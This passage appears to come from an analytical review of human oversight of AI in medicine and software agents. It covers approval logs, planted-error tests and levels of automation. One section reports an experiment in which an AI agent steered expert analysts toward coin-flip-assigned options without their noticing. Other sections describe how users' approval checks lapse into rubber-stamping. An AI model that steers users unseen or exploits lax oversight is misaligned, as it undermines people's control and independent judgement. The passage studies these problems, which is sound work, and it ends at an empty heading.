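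Whether advice is attributed to an AI system may matter less than the advice itself. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to trust confident advice. The fluency of language models is a common worry for the same reason, because well-written text can sound more certain than is justified. The studies in Sánchez's review did not directly test the effect of fluency. A good test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy prose.

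### When a system seems less autonomous than it is

A doctor's signature can hide how autonomous a system is. If a doctor signs draft mammogram reports without opening the images, the software is in practice deciding which women to clear. Yet the hospital's records and the letter each woman receives present the decision as the doctor's. She may well trust the result because a doctor signed it. The doctor may also believe that she is deciding, which makes the difference between apparent and actual autonomy harder to notice than it is in a car.

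In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts notice such influence. They asked 50 professional analysts to work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysts faced four analytical choices, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each choice and for the recommendation, and the agent then made the best honest case for that answer. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

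Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favored, so the match can't be explained by both sides independently reaching the same sound conclusion. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the options it favored in the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. If this result holds up, the agent exerted most of its influence through the analysis, and a manager who made sure that a person took the final decision would have missed most of that influence.

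More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Experts can also be unaware of other influences on their judgment. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices in property listings. Estate agents followed those prices as closely as students did but largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

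None of the analysts made a mistake by following the agent, since both options were defensible, and it can be sensible to save effort on a choice that could go either way. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had persuaded people or they had simply gone along with it. The greater risk is a loss of diversity in analysts' opinions. In the experiment, coin flips decided which way each analyst's agent leaned, so the leans varied. A commercial agent would probably lean the same way for everybody, so 50 analysts who each believed they had used their own judgement could in effect be giving one opinion.

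The agent in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) is Claude Code, the company's product for writing and running software. An approver could look for an agent's influence on analysts' judgment by asking them to write down their choices before they consult it, much as PRAIM's doctors had to commit to a reading first.

### What approvals of agents reveal

Companies that sell agents can observe reliance on a larger scale than any experiment could, because their logs record what users approve and when they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed such logs from Claude Code for late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

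Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong.

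If that is right, more automatic approval is a sign that users' trust is well calibrated. Over hundreds of sessions, they have learned which jobs the agent does well and moved their attention to where it is needed. But the figures would look the same if users had grown complacent and stopped looking, perhaps because they were tired of clicking and had gone a long time without a disaster.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. A turn without approvals can include many more actions, so if turns doubled in length, 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Users also stop the agent for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to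 carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start, and may have been keener on automatic approval from the beginning.

Approval logs can't distinguish calibrated trust from complacency, because they don't show what users would have done about a serious error. Finding out requires planting one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If a check catches so few errors, it is worthwhile only when the expected loss from an unchecked action is more than seven times the burden of checking.

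Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that fall could be reasonable, since 50 harmless commands are some evidence that the next one is harmless too. But complacency more likely explains most of the misses, because a command takes only seconds to read and a bad one can destroy a database, so reading would be worthwhile even if dangerous commands were very rare. The fall during a session is harder to interpret, because testers who approve everything without reading may get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones.

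The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Still, its data from ordinary use are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of plans for a whole job. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself, but people do seem to think harder when they have a real choice to make. They might supervise an agent better if it asked rarely, and about things that mattered, than if it asked all the time.

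In August 2026 Anthropic replaced user approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Many people will now start with the agent acting without their approval, so future logs of automatic approval will be weaker evidence of whom or what they trust. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review risky changes to live systems.

Hospitals could also measure reliance with planted errors. A screening programme could add old mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's daily list, label them "normal", and count how many she catches. This would measure her value of *d* under ordinary working conditions without harming anyone. The programme would need to tell radiologists about the tests, though not when they would happen, and a radiologist who expected a test might be more careful than usual.

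### Users nobody trained

Most classic research on trust in automation involved pilots, plant operators and other people trained on one system for one job. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI falls outside what this research tested. Earlier systems usually automated some of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues set out, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Pak and colleagues argue that generative AI automates all four at once, for people without training, in any subject.

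Suppose a man pastes his blood test results into a chatbot. It picks out the abnormal values, works out what they might mean, recommends that he stop taking a supplement, and writes an email to his doctor. A nurse using a warning display would at least know what it monitors and what its alarms usually miss, but the man has probably never learned how the chatbot fails. Whatever he has learned about its mistakes with blood tests may not apply if he then asks about his tax return.

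Pak and colleagues are especially concerned about the "lumberjack effect", in which better routine performance comes with worse failures, as a taller tree falls harder. They call it an open empirical question whether the effect will persist, intensify or take another form with generative AI. Their paper is a commentary that sets out what researchers should study and reports no new experiment.

The claim about all four stages needs qualification. A chatbot that only answers leaves the last stage largely to its user, who still has to stop taking the supplement or send the email. An agent connected to the user's accounts could send the email itself. Users also differ in how much training they have in the tool and in the subject. A radiologist who asks a chatbot about a mammogram has no training in the tool but is well trained in the subject, so she can often recognise a bad answer.

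The man with the blood test cannot, so he has almost no chance of catching an error by rereading the answer. Checking it himself is therefore not worth even a minute, however much harm a mistake could do. Unlike a pilot in trouble, he can wait and ask someone who knows. Whether he does depends on his realising that he needs to, and a confident, well-written answer gives him little reason to think so.

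## Professional autonomy and human oversight

A radiologist can trust an AI system exactly as much as it deserves and still have little say over what happens to her patient. Her hospital may expect her to follow the system anyway, or may blame her for a decision the system made. It therefore helps to split professional autonomy into three parts:

- **Authority:** she may decide, and her decision takes effect.
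- **Competence:** she can decide well, which includes noticing when the system is wrong.
- **Answerability:** she has to explain the result and face the consequences if it is bad.

Answerability is a burden, but it counts as part of autonomy because professionals usually get their authority in exchange for it. A hospital lets a radiologist clear a mammogram on her own judgement partly because it knows whom to ask if she was wrong. Without AI, the same person usually has the authority, the competence and the answerability. An AI system can take over some of the professional's authority, or weaken her competence, while she remains as answerable as before.

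### An argument that AI support reduces autonomy

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI can reduce the autonomy of the people whose decisions it supports. They mean autonomy within one domain, such as diagnosis, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be autonomous in a domain, people need competence in it, and the values they act on there must be their own.
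2. Competence with a tool includes knowing when to rely on it and when to question it.
3. People can know this only if something warns them when the tool may be failing.
4. Most AI systems are opaque and come with no reliable warning.
5. So people are less competent decision-makers while they use these systems.
6. Long use also erodes their skill and their confidence in deciding alone.
7. It can shift their values without their noticing, and they cannot endorse or reject a change they are unaware of.
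8. AI support therefore threatens autonomy both immediately and over time.

Human oversight depends heavily on warning signs of error, which an AI system may not give. A radiologist running an MRI scanner pauses the scan when she sees that a patient is not holding his breath, because she knows the images will be poor. But a neural network can give a wrong answer to an unusual image and report high confidence in it.

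Users can be warned about an AI system's likely errors even when its reasoning is opaque. A radiologist can learn which cases a colleague tends to get wrong without knowing how he thinks. If her hospital tells her that the software misses more cancers in dense tissue, she can use that warning even if nobody can explain any single output. Buijsman and colleagues accept something close to this, since they suggest alerting users to inputs unlike the system's training data. Their conclusion therefore applies to how most systems are built now and might not hold for better-designed ones, though they concede that evidence for such alerts is still lacking.

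The inference that the software lowers competence is also too hasty. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90% of cases correctly alone and 95% with the software, but can no longer tell which of her answers to doubt. Buijsman and colleagues focus on that loss, but her patients would probably care more about the improvement in her diagnoses.

The claim about long-term loss of skill is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies suggest it is far from settled. The claim about values is more original. In screening, one such value is how many healthy women it is acceptable to recall to find one more cancer. A radiologist who works for years with software that rarely recommends a recall might come to see its low recall rate as normal. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's.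 Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it did not. The experiment was one short session, though, and the idea that such shifts build up over years is a conjecture.

Buijsman and colleagues accept some losses of autonomy. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with AI. Where the loss matters, they would rather give people a separate task than have them correct the AI's work. In one Swedish study, a radiologist and an AI system read mammograms independently, and a flag from either sent the woman for further tests. Screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept reading without help. This arrangement protects the radiologist's competence but somewhat reduces her authority, because the AI's flag counts even if she disagrees. The reduction is probably small, since a second radiologist's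 flag would also constrain her.

### Three hard cases

A doctor may have full authority to override the software but be unable to tell when she should. If the software is right about 980 of 1,000 images and she reverses its answer on 50 of them, chosen more or less at random, she will on average correct one error and introduce 49. Her patients would be better off if she never overrode it.

Doctors can be penalised for overriding a system even when their judgement is sound. NarxCare is an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them. It uses the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows that the painkillers were for a pet can see that the score is misleading. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences or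 being prosecuted.

This doctor is competent and her values are her own, so she meets both conditions in the argument above. But Buijsman and colleagues rightly say that she has lost autonomy, and they trace the loss to the rules around the system. Her case is a good reason to treat authority as a separate part of autonomy. This does not mean doctors should be free to ignore such a system, since careless opioid prescribing kills people. A fairer rule would require review of bad decisions to follow the score as well as bad decisions to depart from it.

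In the last case, a junior gains autonomy because the AI supplies knowledge she lacks. In *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) studied the work of intensive-care nurses, who must wait for a physician's approval before giving many drugs. They predict that AI could let nurses analyse medical data and deliver some treatments themselves, while physicians might lose some autonomy over data analysis. They based this prediction on observations of 30 shifts in six units with about 559 staff, and on interviews with 12 unit heads. They did not measure autonomy after the introduction of AI.

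Whether such a nurse is more autonomous depends on what she contributes. If she suspects that a patient is about to deteriorate and uses the AI to test her hunch, her judgement still matters. If she gives whatever drug the software names, she depends on a program instead of a physician, and the program cannot share the blame. One test is whether she catches a bad recommendation that someone with her training should catch. Bienefeld and colleagues say that the change would require new training, new roles and new rules on legal accountability. Without them, the nurse could be held responsible for decisions she was not trained to make.

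### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct and stop a system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that it must be deliberate. Somebody must assign it to particular people and train them, and it succeeds only if harm becomes less likely or less severe. A nurse who happens to notice a strange output helps, but a hospital that relies on such chance discoveries has no oversight.

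It usually takes one of three forms:

- **Approving each action**, often called having a "human in the loop". A doctor signs every draft report before the software files it.
- **Monitoring with power to intervene**, or a "human on the loop". The software files reports itself while someone watches and can halt it.
- **Auditing afterwards.** A senior radiologist rechecks a sample of last month's cleared images, and the hospital changes or withdraws the software if she finds too many errors.

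How well an audit protects patients depends on how quickly an error does harm. A cancer missed in a screening mammogram may still be treatable a month later, but a missed brain haemorrhage often will not be. Approval can catch the haemorrhage in time, but an approver sees cases one at a time and may never notice that the software does worse on images from a particular scanner. An audit could reveal that pattern.

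Hospitals can combine these forms of oversight. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, emergency doctors review an AI system's findings on head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance. This covers more kinds of failure, as long as each person knows what the others are not checking.

### When oversight is only nominal

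Oversight is nominal when someone formally supervises a system but has little chance of preventing harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the outcome. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does an objection form that nobody reads.
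- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system, the case and the likely effects of stepping in.
- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and not only to finish the list.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and oversight is effective when that person also has the right intentions. It follows that if a hospital gives a doctor too little information to judge a draft report, she is not fully responsible for a cancer she misses, even if she signed the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

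A lack of time, which is not on the list, can cause several of the conditions to fail at once. Suppose a doctor has to approve 600 draft reports in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check 240 and must sign the other 360 unchecked. Even if she catches three-quarters of the errors in the reports she checks, she catches only 30% overall. The hospital's records will still show that a doctor approved every report. Explaining each output in more detail would not help much, since she has no time to read the explanations, but adding a second doctor would double the share of errors caught.

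Other proposals try to improve overseers or their jobs. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, expect clinicians to turn from practitioners into supervisors of AI, and want hospitals to teach and certify the skills this requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that satisfying work could encourage overseers to have the right intentions. Both ideas are sensible, but neither would give more time to the doctor who has 48 seconds per report.

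The four conditions are vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Gaube and colleagues' standard, a reduction in harm, is easier to test in principle, but a hospital may need years of data to see an effect on rare errors. The conditions are probably most useful before a system goes live, for rejecting arrangements that clearly cannot work. The remaining arrangements could then be tested with planted errors.

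### What workers say

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they already used. Six worked in healthcare, five worked in finance, and five held management roles or worked under automated scheduling. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, and participants demonstrated the system at their workplace. Most of the systems flagged findings on scans, decided on loans or drew up work schedules, and few were software agents, despite the paper's title. Lee and colleagues sort the systems by the role they played.

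When the AI acted as an assistant, it advised clinicians, who made the decisions and were responsible for the results. They mainly wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it might perform less well because a scan was of poor quality or differed from the training data. He also thought that experts and trainees needed different explanations but got the same one.

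When the AI acted as an arbiter, it approved or refused loans and bank staff told customers the decision. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker. Another had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers and could not explain why. Some knew that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had little or no way to enter this into the system. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this situation, in which workers must answer for decisions they have no authority over.

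When the AI acted as a manager, it assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. A recruiting director could formally reject a recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The director's problem is a milder version of the opioid doctor's. Restaurant workers were less interested in why the AI made a single assignment than in why the same colleague always got the same station.

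A scale that ranks systems by autonomy alone would miss some of these differences, since the same automatic refusal is easier to accept if staff can explain and correct it. But the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the type of work, because all six clinicians worked with an AI assistant and all five finance workers with an AI arbiter. Some of the finance workers' complaints may therefore stem from banking rather than the AI's role. Studying a hospital where AI clears mammograms alone would help separate the two, because its doctors might have to explain to patients why nobody had looked at their images.

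For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants were fairly comfortable with an agent that books appointments or arranges referrals, but much less comfortable with one that acts on uncertain clinical judgements. They expected to remain responsible for the actions they delegated. Many expected that checking the agent's work would take up some of the time it saved, and one nurse worried that she would never feel finished because the agent would still be running after her shift. Some feared losing control of their work, while others saw supervising agents as a new professional role.

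These are mostly predictions, because few participants had used anything like the agents under discussion. The interviewers described such agents beforehand, which may have shaped the participants' answers. People interested in AI were also probably more likely to volunteer. Mache and colleagues did not measure workload, stress or patient outcomes.

A more basic limit of interviews is that people can be unaware of how much a system influences them, as the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment were. A radiologist who says that humans "make the final call", as one did in Lee and colleagues' study, could be unaware of the system's influence. Interviews are better evidence of what happens to people who disagree with a system and of who has to deal with angry customers, both of which usage logs would rarely record.

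### Assigning levels task by task

Intensive care offers an example of professionals and developers choosing levels of automation for each task. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) identifies six core tasks from observation. In three rounds, 19 data scientists judged how far AI should take over each task, and they saw the group's anonymous answers between rounds. The researchers also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses.

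At level 1, AI adds little. At level 2, it helps, but people are always needed. At level 3, it could work alone, but people make it more reliable. At level 4, it does the task, and people step in only to deal with problems.

| Task | Level chosen by the data scientists | Share who thought AI should be used |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 100% |
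| Analysing medical data | 3 | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 92% |
| Making diagnoses | 2 | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 0% |

The clinicians broadly agreed with these levels, except that they were keener on AI for diagnosis. Some data scientists opposed using AI for diagnosis, partly because they thought it would threaten doctors' professional identity, but no clinician raised that worry. The clinicians cared more about whether AI would help patients, and they wanted the final say because a standard answer can be wrong for a particular person. For monitoring, they wanted the AI to be reliable enough that they would not have to watch it, since otherwise they would be doing the job twice.

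The data scientists' consensus is weaker than it looks. Seeing the group's answers may have pushed some of them to conform. When the paper reports agreement on levels, it also counts one expert as 9.1% and two as 18.2%, which fits 11 respondents rather than 19. Its judgements of what AI can do are old, since it came out in July 2024.

For systems that clinicians can neither interpret nor control, Bienefeld and colleagues recommend fully automating the task if the system is almost perfectly reliable. Otherwise, they recommend avoiding the system or making someone other than the clinician accountable. This avoids nominal oversight, in which a doctor signs off on outputs she cannot judge, but near-perfect reliability is hard to establish when errors are rare and serious. Making the developer liable may help to compensate a harmed patient and gives the developer a reason to improve the system,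 but it does not provide a check on the system's outputs.

### The patient's interest

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family councils in an American hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions scored 1.38. In the interviews, participants wanted a clinician to interpret the AI's output and make the final decision. Telling all patients how AI is used in their care scored 4.48, but the right to opt out scored 3.33.

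The sample was 95% white, and 81% had at least a bachelor's degree. Council members advise hospitals and may know more about them than most patients do. A language model did the first round of coding, and its agreement with human coders was only fair, about as low as the human coders' agreement with each other.

Stein and colleagues propose three levels of patient involvement. Patients would be told about low-risk systems, asked to agree to intermediate ones, such as AI scribes, and asked for full informed consent to high-risk ones after a discussion of risks and alternatives. Unusually, the proposal accounts for nominal oversight by requiring informed consent for a system that doctors are very likely to follow uncritically, much as it would for one that acts alone. Software that drafts mammogram reports could therefore need full informed consent if doctors tended to sign the reports without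 checking them.

One could object to caring about professional autonomy at all. Society lets doctors use their own judgement because it helps patients. If software makes better decisions alone than a doctor does with the power to overrule it, her autonomy harms patients, and she has no right to impose that harm on them. The clinicians in intensive care seemed to accept this reasoning when they put patients' benefit ahead of their own status.

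The objection is largely right, but it supports less automation than it might seem to. A doctor's judgement can help patients in ways that comparisons of average accuracy don't measure. She may know that a blood pressure that would be alarming in most people is normal for a particular patient, and she can take over when the software fails. She can also explain a decision to the patient and change it when she learns something new. Her own interests matter too, since control over one's work tends to reduce stress and staff turnover. They are reasons to design her job well, but they don't justify letting her make worse decisions about other people's health.

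Stein and colleagues' results also do not show that patients would accept worse care to have a human decide. The researchers did not ask whether patients would still want a doctor to have the final say if this meant more missed cancers. The answer might depend on how many more would be missed and whether the patient could talk to the doctor.

PRAIM gives a rough idea of the benefits and harms of one form of professional autonomy. Its radiologists were free to overrule the "normal" label, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses and almost a hundred unnecessary recalls for each one. The women being screened have a better claim than the radiologists to decide whether the diagnoses justify the recalls.

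## How the tensions change as autonomy rises

Pak and colleagues worry about the lumberjack effect, a long-standing claim in human-factors research that automating more of a task improves routine work but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. If it is true, a hospital whose AI drafts mammogram reports is more vulnerable when the AI fails than one whose AI only marks suspicious spots, and regulators have a good reason to treat the two differently.

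### Eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA) on the same task. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

The experiments measured different things, such as how quickly people found a fault or how far they let a reading drift from its target, so the researchers compared rankings rather than raw results. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and then ranked the results, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if every step up in automation raised the outcome, −1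 if every step lowered it, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern. The researchers averaged tau across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| Outcome as automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | less than 0.001 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
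| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is convincing, since only one of the 16 experiments found the reverse. The harm to recovery is less certain. Recovery got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and the p-value of 0.031 comes from a test that looked for an effect in only one direction. A test for an effect in either direction would give about 0.06. The average tau of −0.337 shows that recovery tended to get worse, but not by how much. Situation awareness, people's grasp of what the process and its automation are doing, fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

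The researchers then looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated version went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. They suggested that people who still choose the action stay aware of the situation and so recover better. This may be the most useful idea in the meta-analysis for anyone writing rules, because it suggests where on a scale the danger begins, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery, and members of the same research team ran both. The researchers also found the boundary by searching for patterns after they had the results.

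*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives the idea some indirect support. In its experiment, a computer found and identified a target, then either left the pilot to decide whether to fire or handled the rest itself. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster when monitoring. This suggests they were paying more attention, but it does not show how well they would have coped if the computer had failed.

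### The dispute about expert crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim on licensed nuclear power crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews worked either manually or with help from a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. Partway through, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation made no measurable difference to the crews' workload or to how they handled the fault, and it increased their situation awareness.

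Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and one would expect a system that helps crews deal with faults to help with that one. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not compare it with performance during a fault. Its test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Finally, Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to operators' reports of feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation.

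Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the point about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). In 2024, a critic pointed out that every scenario had included a stuck valve, so the crews had probably stopped being surprised after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews still varied a lot in whether and when they found the right response. They also complained that in most experiments the automation stops for no apparent reason, while in several air accidents it kept running on bad data from a faulty sensor.

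That complaint weakens the first objection, and it matters for medicine. If software that reads mammograms goes offline, everybody notices. It would be more dangerous if a change of scanner made the software miss a certain kind of cancer while still producing confident results. The recovery figure in the meta-analysis covers only complete breakdowns, so it is a poor guide to that kind of failure.

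The meta-analysis contains almost no evidence about experts. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* identified the four experiments whose participants were not students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. By contrast, Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation* studied experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and reported that some laboratory findings also applied there.

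The claim is also harder to state for complex systems. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, and these combinations can't all be ranked from less to more automated.

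The lumberjack effect seems reasonably well supported for novices doing fairly simple tasks when the automation suddenly stops. Nobody has clearly shown it or ruled it out for experts in complex systems, and Wickens and colleagues agree that this remains open. The effect is also easy to confuse with deskilling. These experiments were far too short for anyone to lose a skill, so they measure changes in attention and understanding during a task. Bainbridge's worry that skills fade over years needs separate evidence.

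### When the trade-off is worth making

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not follow that less automation is better. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two image readers and scores the results out of 100. With system A it loses 10 points on an ordinary case and 30 on a case where the software fails. System B is more automated, so the hospital loses only 4 points on an ordinary case but 60 on a failure. If the software fails in a share *p* of cases, the average losses are:

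A: 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*

B: 4(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 4 + 56*p*

System B is better as long as 36*p* is less than 6, which means that failures occur in fewer than one case in six. One in six would be a very high failure rate, so on these numbers the hospital should buy B. But a point lost in a failure may matter more than a point lost on an ordinary day, for example because it is more likely to be a missed cancer. If failure losses count ten times as much, B is better only when failures occur in fewer than about 2% of cases.

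The last column of the table covers the case where the staff get out of practice with B, so each failure subtracts 80 points instead of 60.

| How much failure losses count | B is better if failures are below | The same, after staff lose practice |
|---|---|---|
| The same as routine losses | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Ten times as much | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| A hundred times as much | 0.2% | 0.12% |

In this example, the loss of practice lowers the threshold by roughly 40%, while each change in the weight given to failures moves it about tenfold. Two people who fully agree about the lumberjack effect could therefore choose different systems if they weigh failures differently.

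All of these numbers are invented, and the meta-analysis cannot replace them with real ones, because ranks do not show how many points anyone loses. A regulator would have to measure the four losses and the failure rate for the product in question, and the failure rate may be the hardest to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.2%, a tester would need about 1,500 cases without a failure, and those cases would have to resemble the ones the product will handle later. Failures can also cluster. A bad software update might spoil every image at one hospital for a week, and the average failure rate for the year could still be low.

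### Supervising and taking over

In the middle of the scale, the machine does the work and a person supervises. The 2014 meta-analysis found no degree of automation in this range that kept the benefits without the drawbacks. Driving is a useful example because level 2 features already require ordinary people to supervise a machine for hours.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 drivers in total, that compared level 2 with manual driving. Mental workload was practically the same in both modes, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium). Supervising the car therefore seems to take about as much effort as driving it. But drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the automation was on, by 0.51 standard deviations.

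They also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone (a difference of 0.28), but this finding is much weaker. It came mostly from three simulator samples, in which the difference was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that journals had favoured positive results on workload and side tasks, but not on where drivers looked, so the result on where drivers looked is the most reliable of the three.

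These results may understate the problem, because in nearly all the studies an experimenter sat in the car, which probably made people behave better than they do alone. Experience also seems to make the problem worse. In two of the on-road studies, drivers who were used to such systems gave more attention to side tasks when the automation was on. However, these results don't measure crashes. A quick look at a billboard may do no harm while the car is steering itself, and the danger depends on how long and how often drivers look away.

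A level 3 driver may look away from the road, and she may not be ready to take over when the car signals her to. If she needs six seconds to look up, understand the traffic and act, a car at 110 km/h will travel about 180 metres in that time. Evidence from real roads is scarce. Vasta and Biondi left level 3 out, partly because they could find only one on-road experiment that compared it with manual driving. Many experiments also stage several failures in one session, though a driver on a real road may meet only one, and people tend to notice later failures more easily than the first.

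A radiologist can be in either position. If she signs reports that the software drafts, she is like the level 2 driver, because the software can be wrong without warning and she has to notice the error herself. If the software clears the easy images and refers the doubtful ones to her, she is more like the level 3 driver, but she has much more time, because the image does not move and she can take ten minutes over it if she needs to. For the cases that the software refers, referral is therefore probably much safer in screening than on the road, but it does not help when the software wrongly clears an image that shows cancer.

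### From advice to approval

Professional autonomy, skill and trust change at different points as a system goes from giving advice to acting alone. When the system only advises, a radiologist keeps full authority and practises the whole task. Her main problem is judging how good the advice is, and people can be badly wrong about this even when the evidence is in front of them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well be gone, but the more interesting result is that the developers misjudged how long their own work had taken.

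Using AI can also affect how much other people trust the professional. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) studied this in medicine and in advising. When an expert failed, people thought less of the expert even if the AI had rescued the result, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. In medicine, people saw the expert as more skilled when an AI checked the work automatically. When the expert chose to call on the AI, ratings did not differ detectably from those of an expert working alone. Asking an AI for help may therefore do little harm to a doctor's reputation, while a system that makes her mistakes visible may do more.

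When the software moves on to drafting the report, the radiologist keeps the same formal authority, but she now sees the software's draft before reading the image herself. This step also crosses the suggested boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. Reading the image first showed her every disagreement between herself and the software, whereas starting from a draft shows her only the ones she notices. She therefore gets less practice at searching images and less information about when the software is wrong. Without her knowing, her skill may decline and her trust may stop matching the software's reliability. This harm is a reasonable inference, but nobody seems to have measured it by following radiologists from one arrangement to the other.

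### From approval to unattended operation

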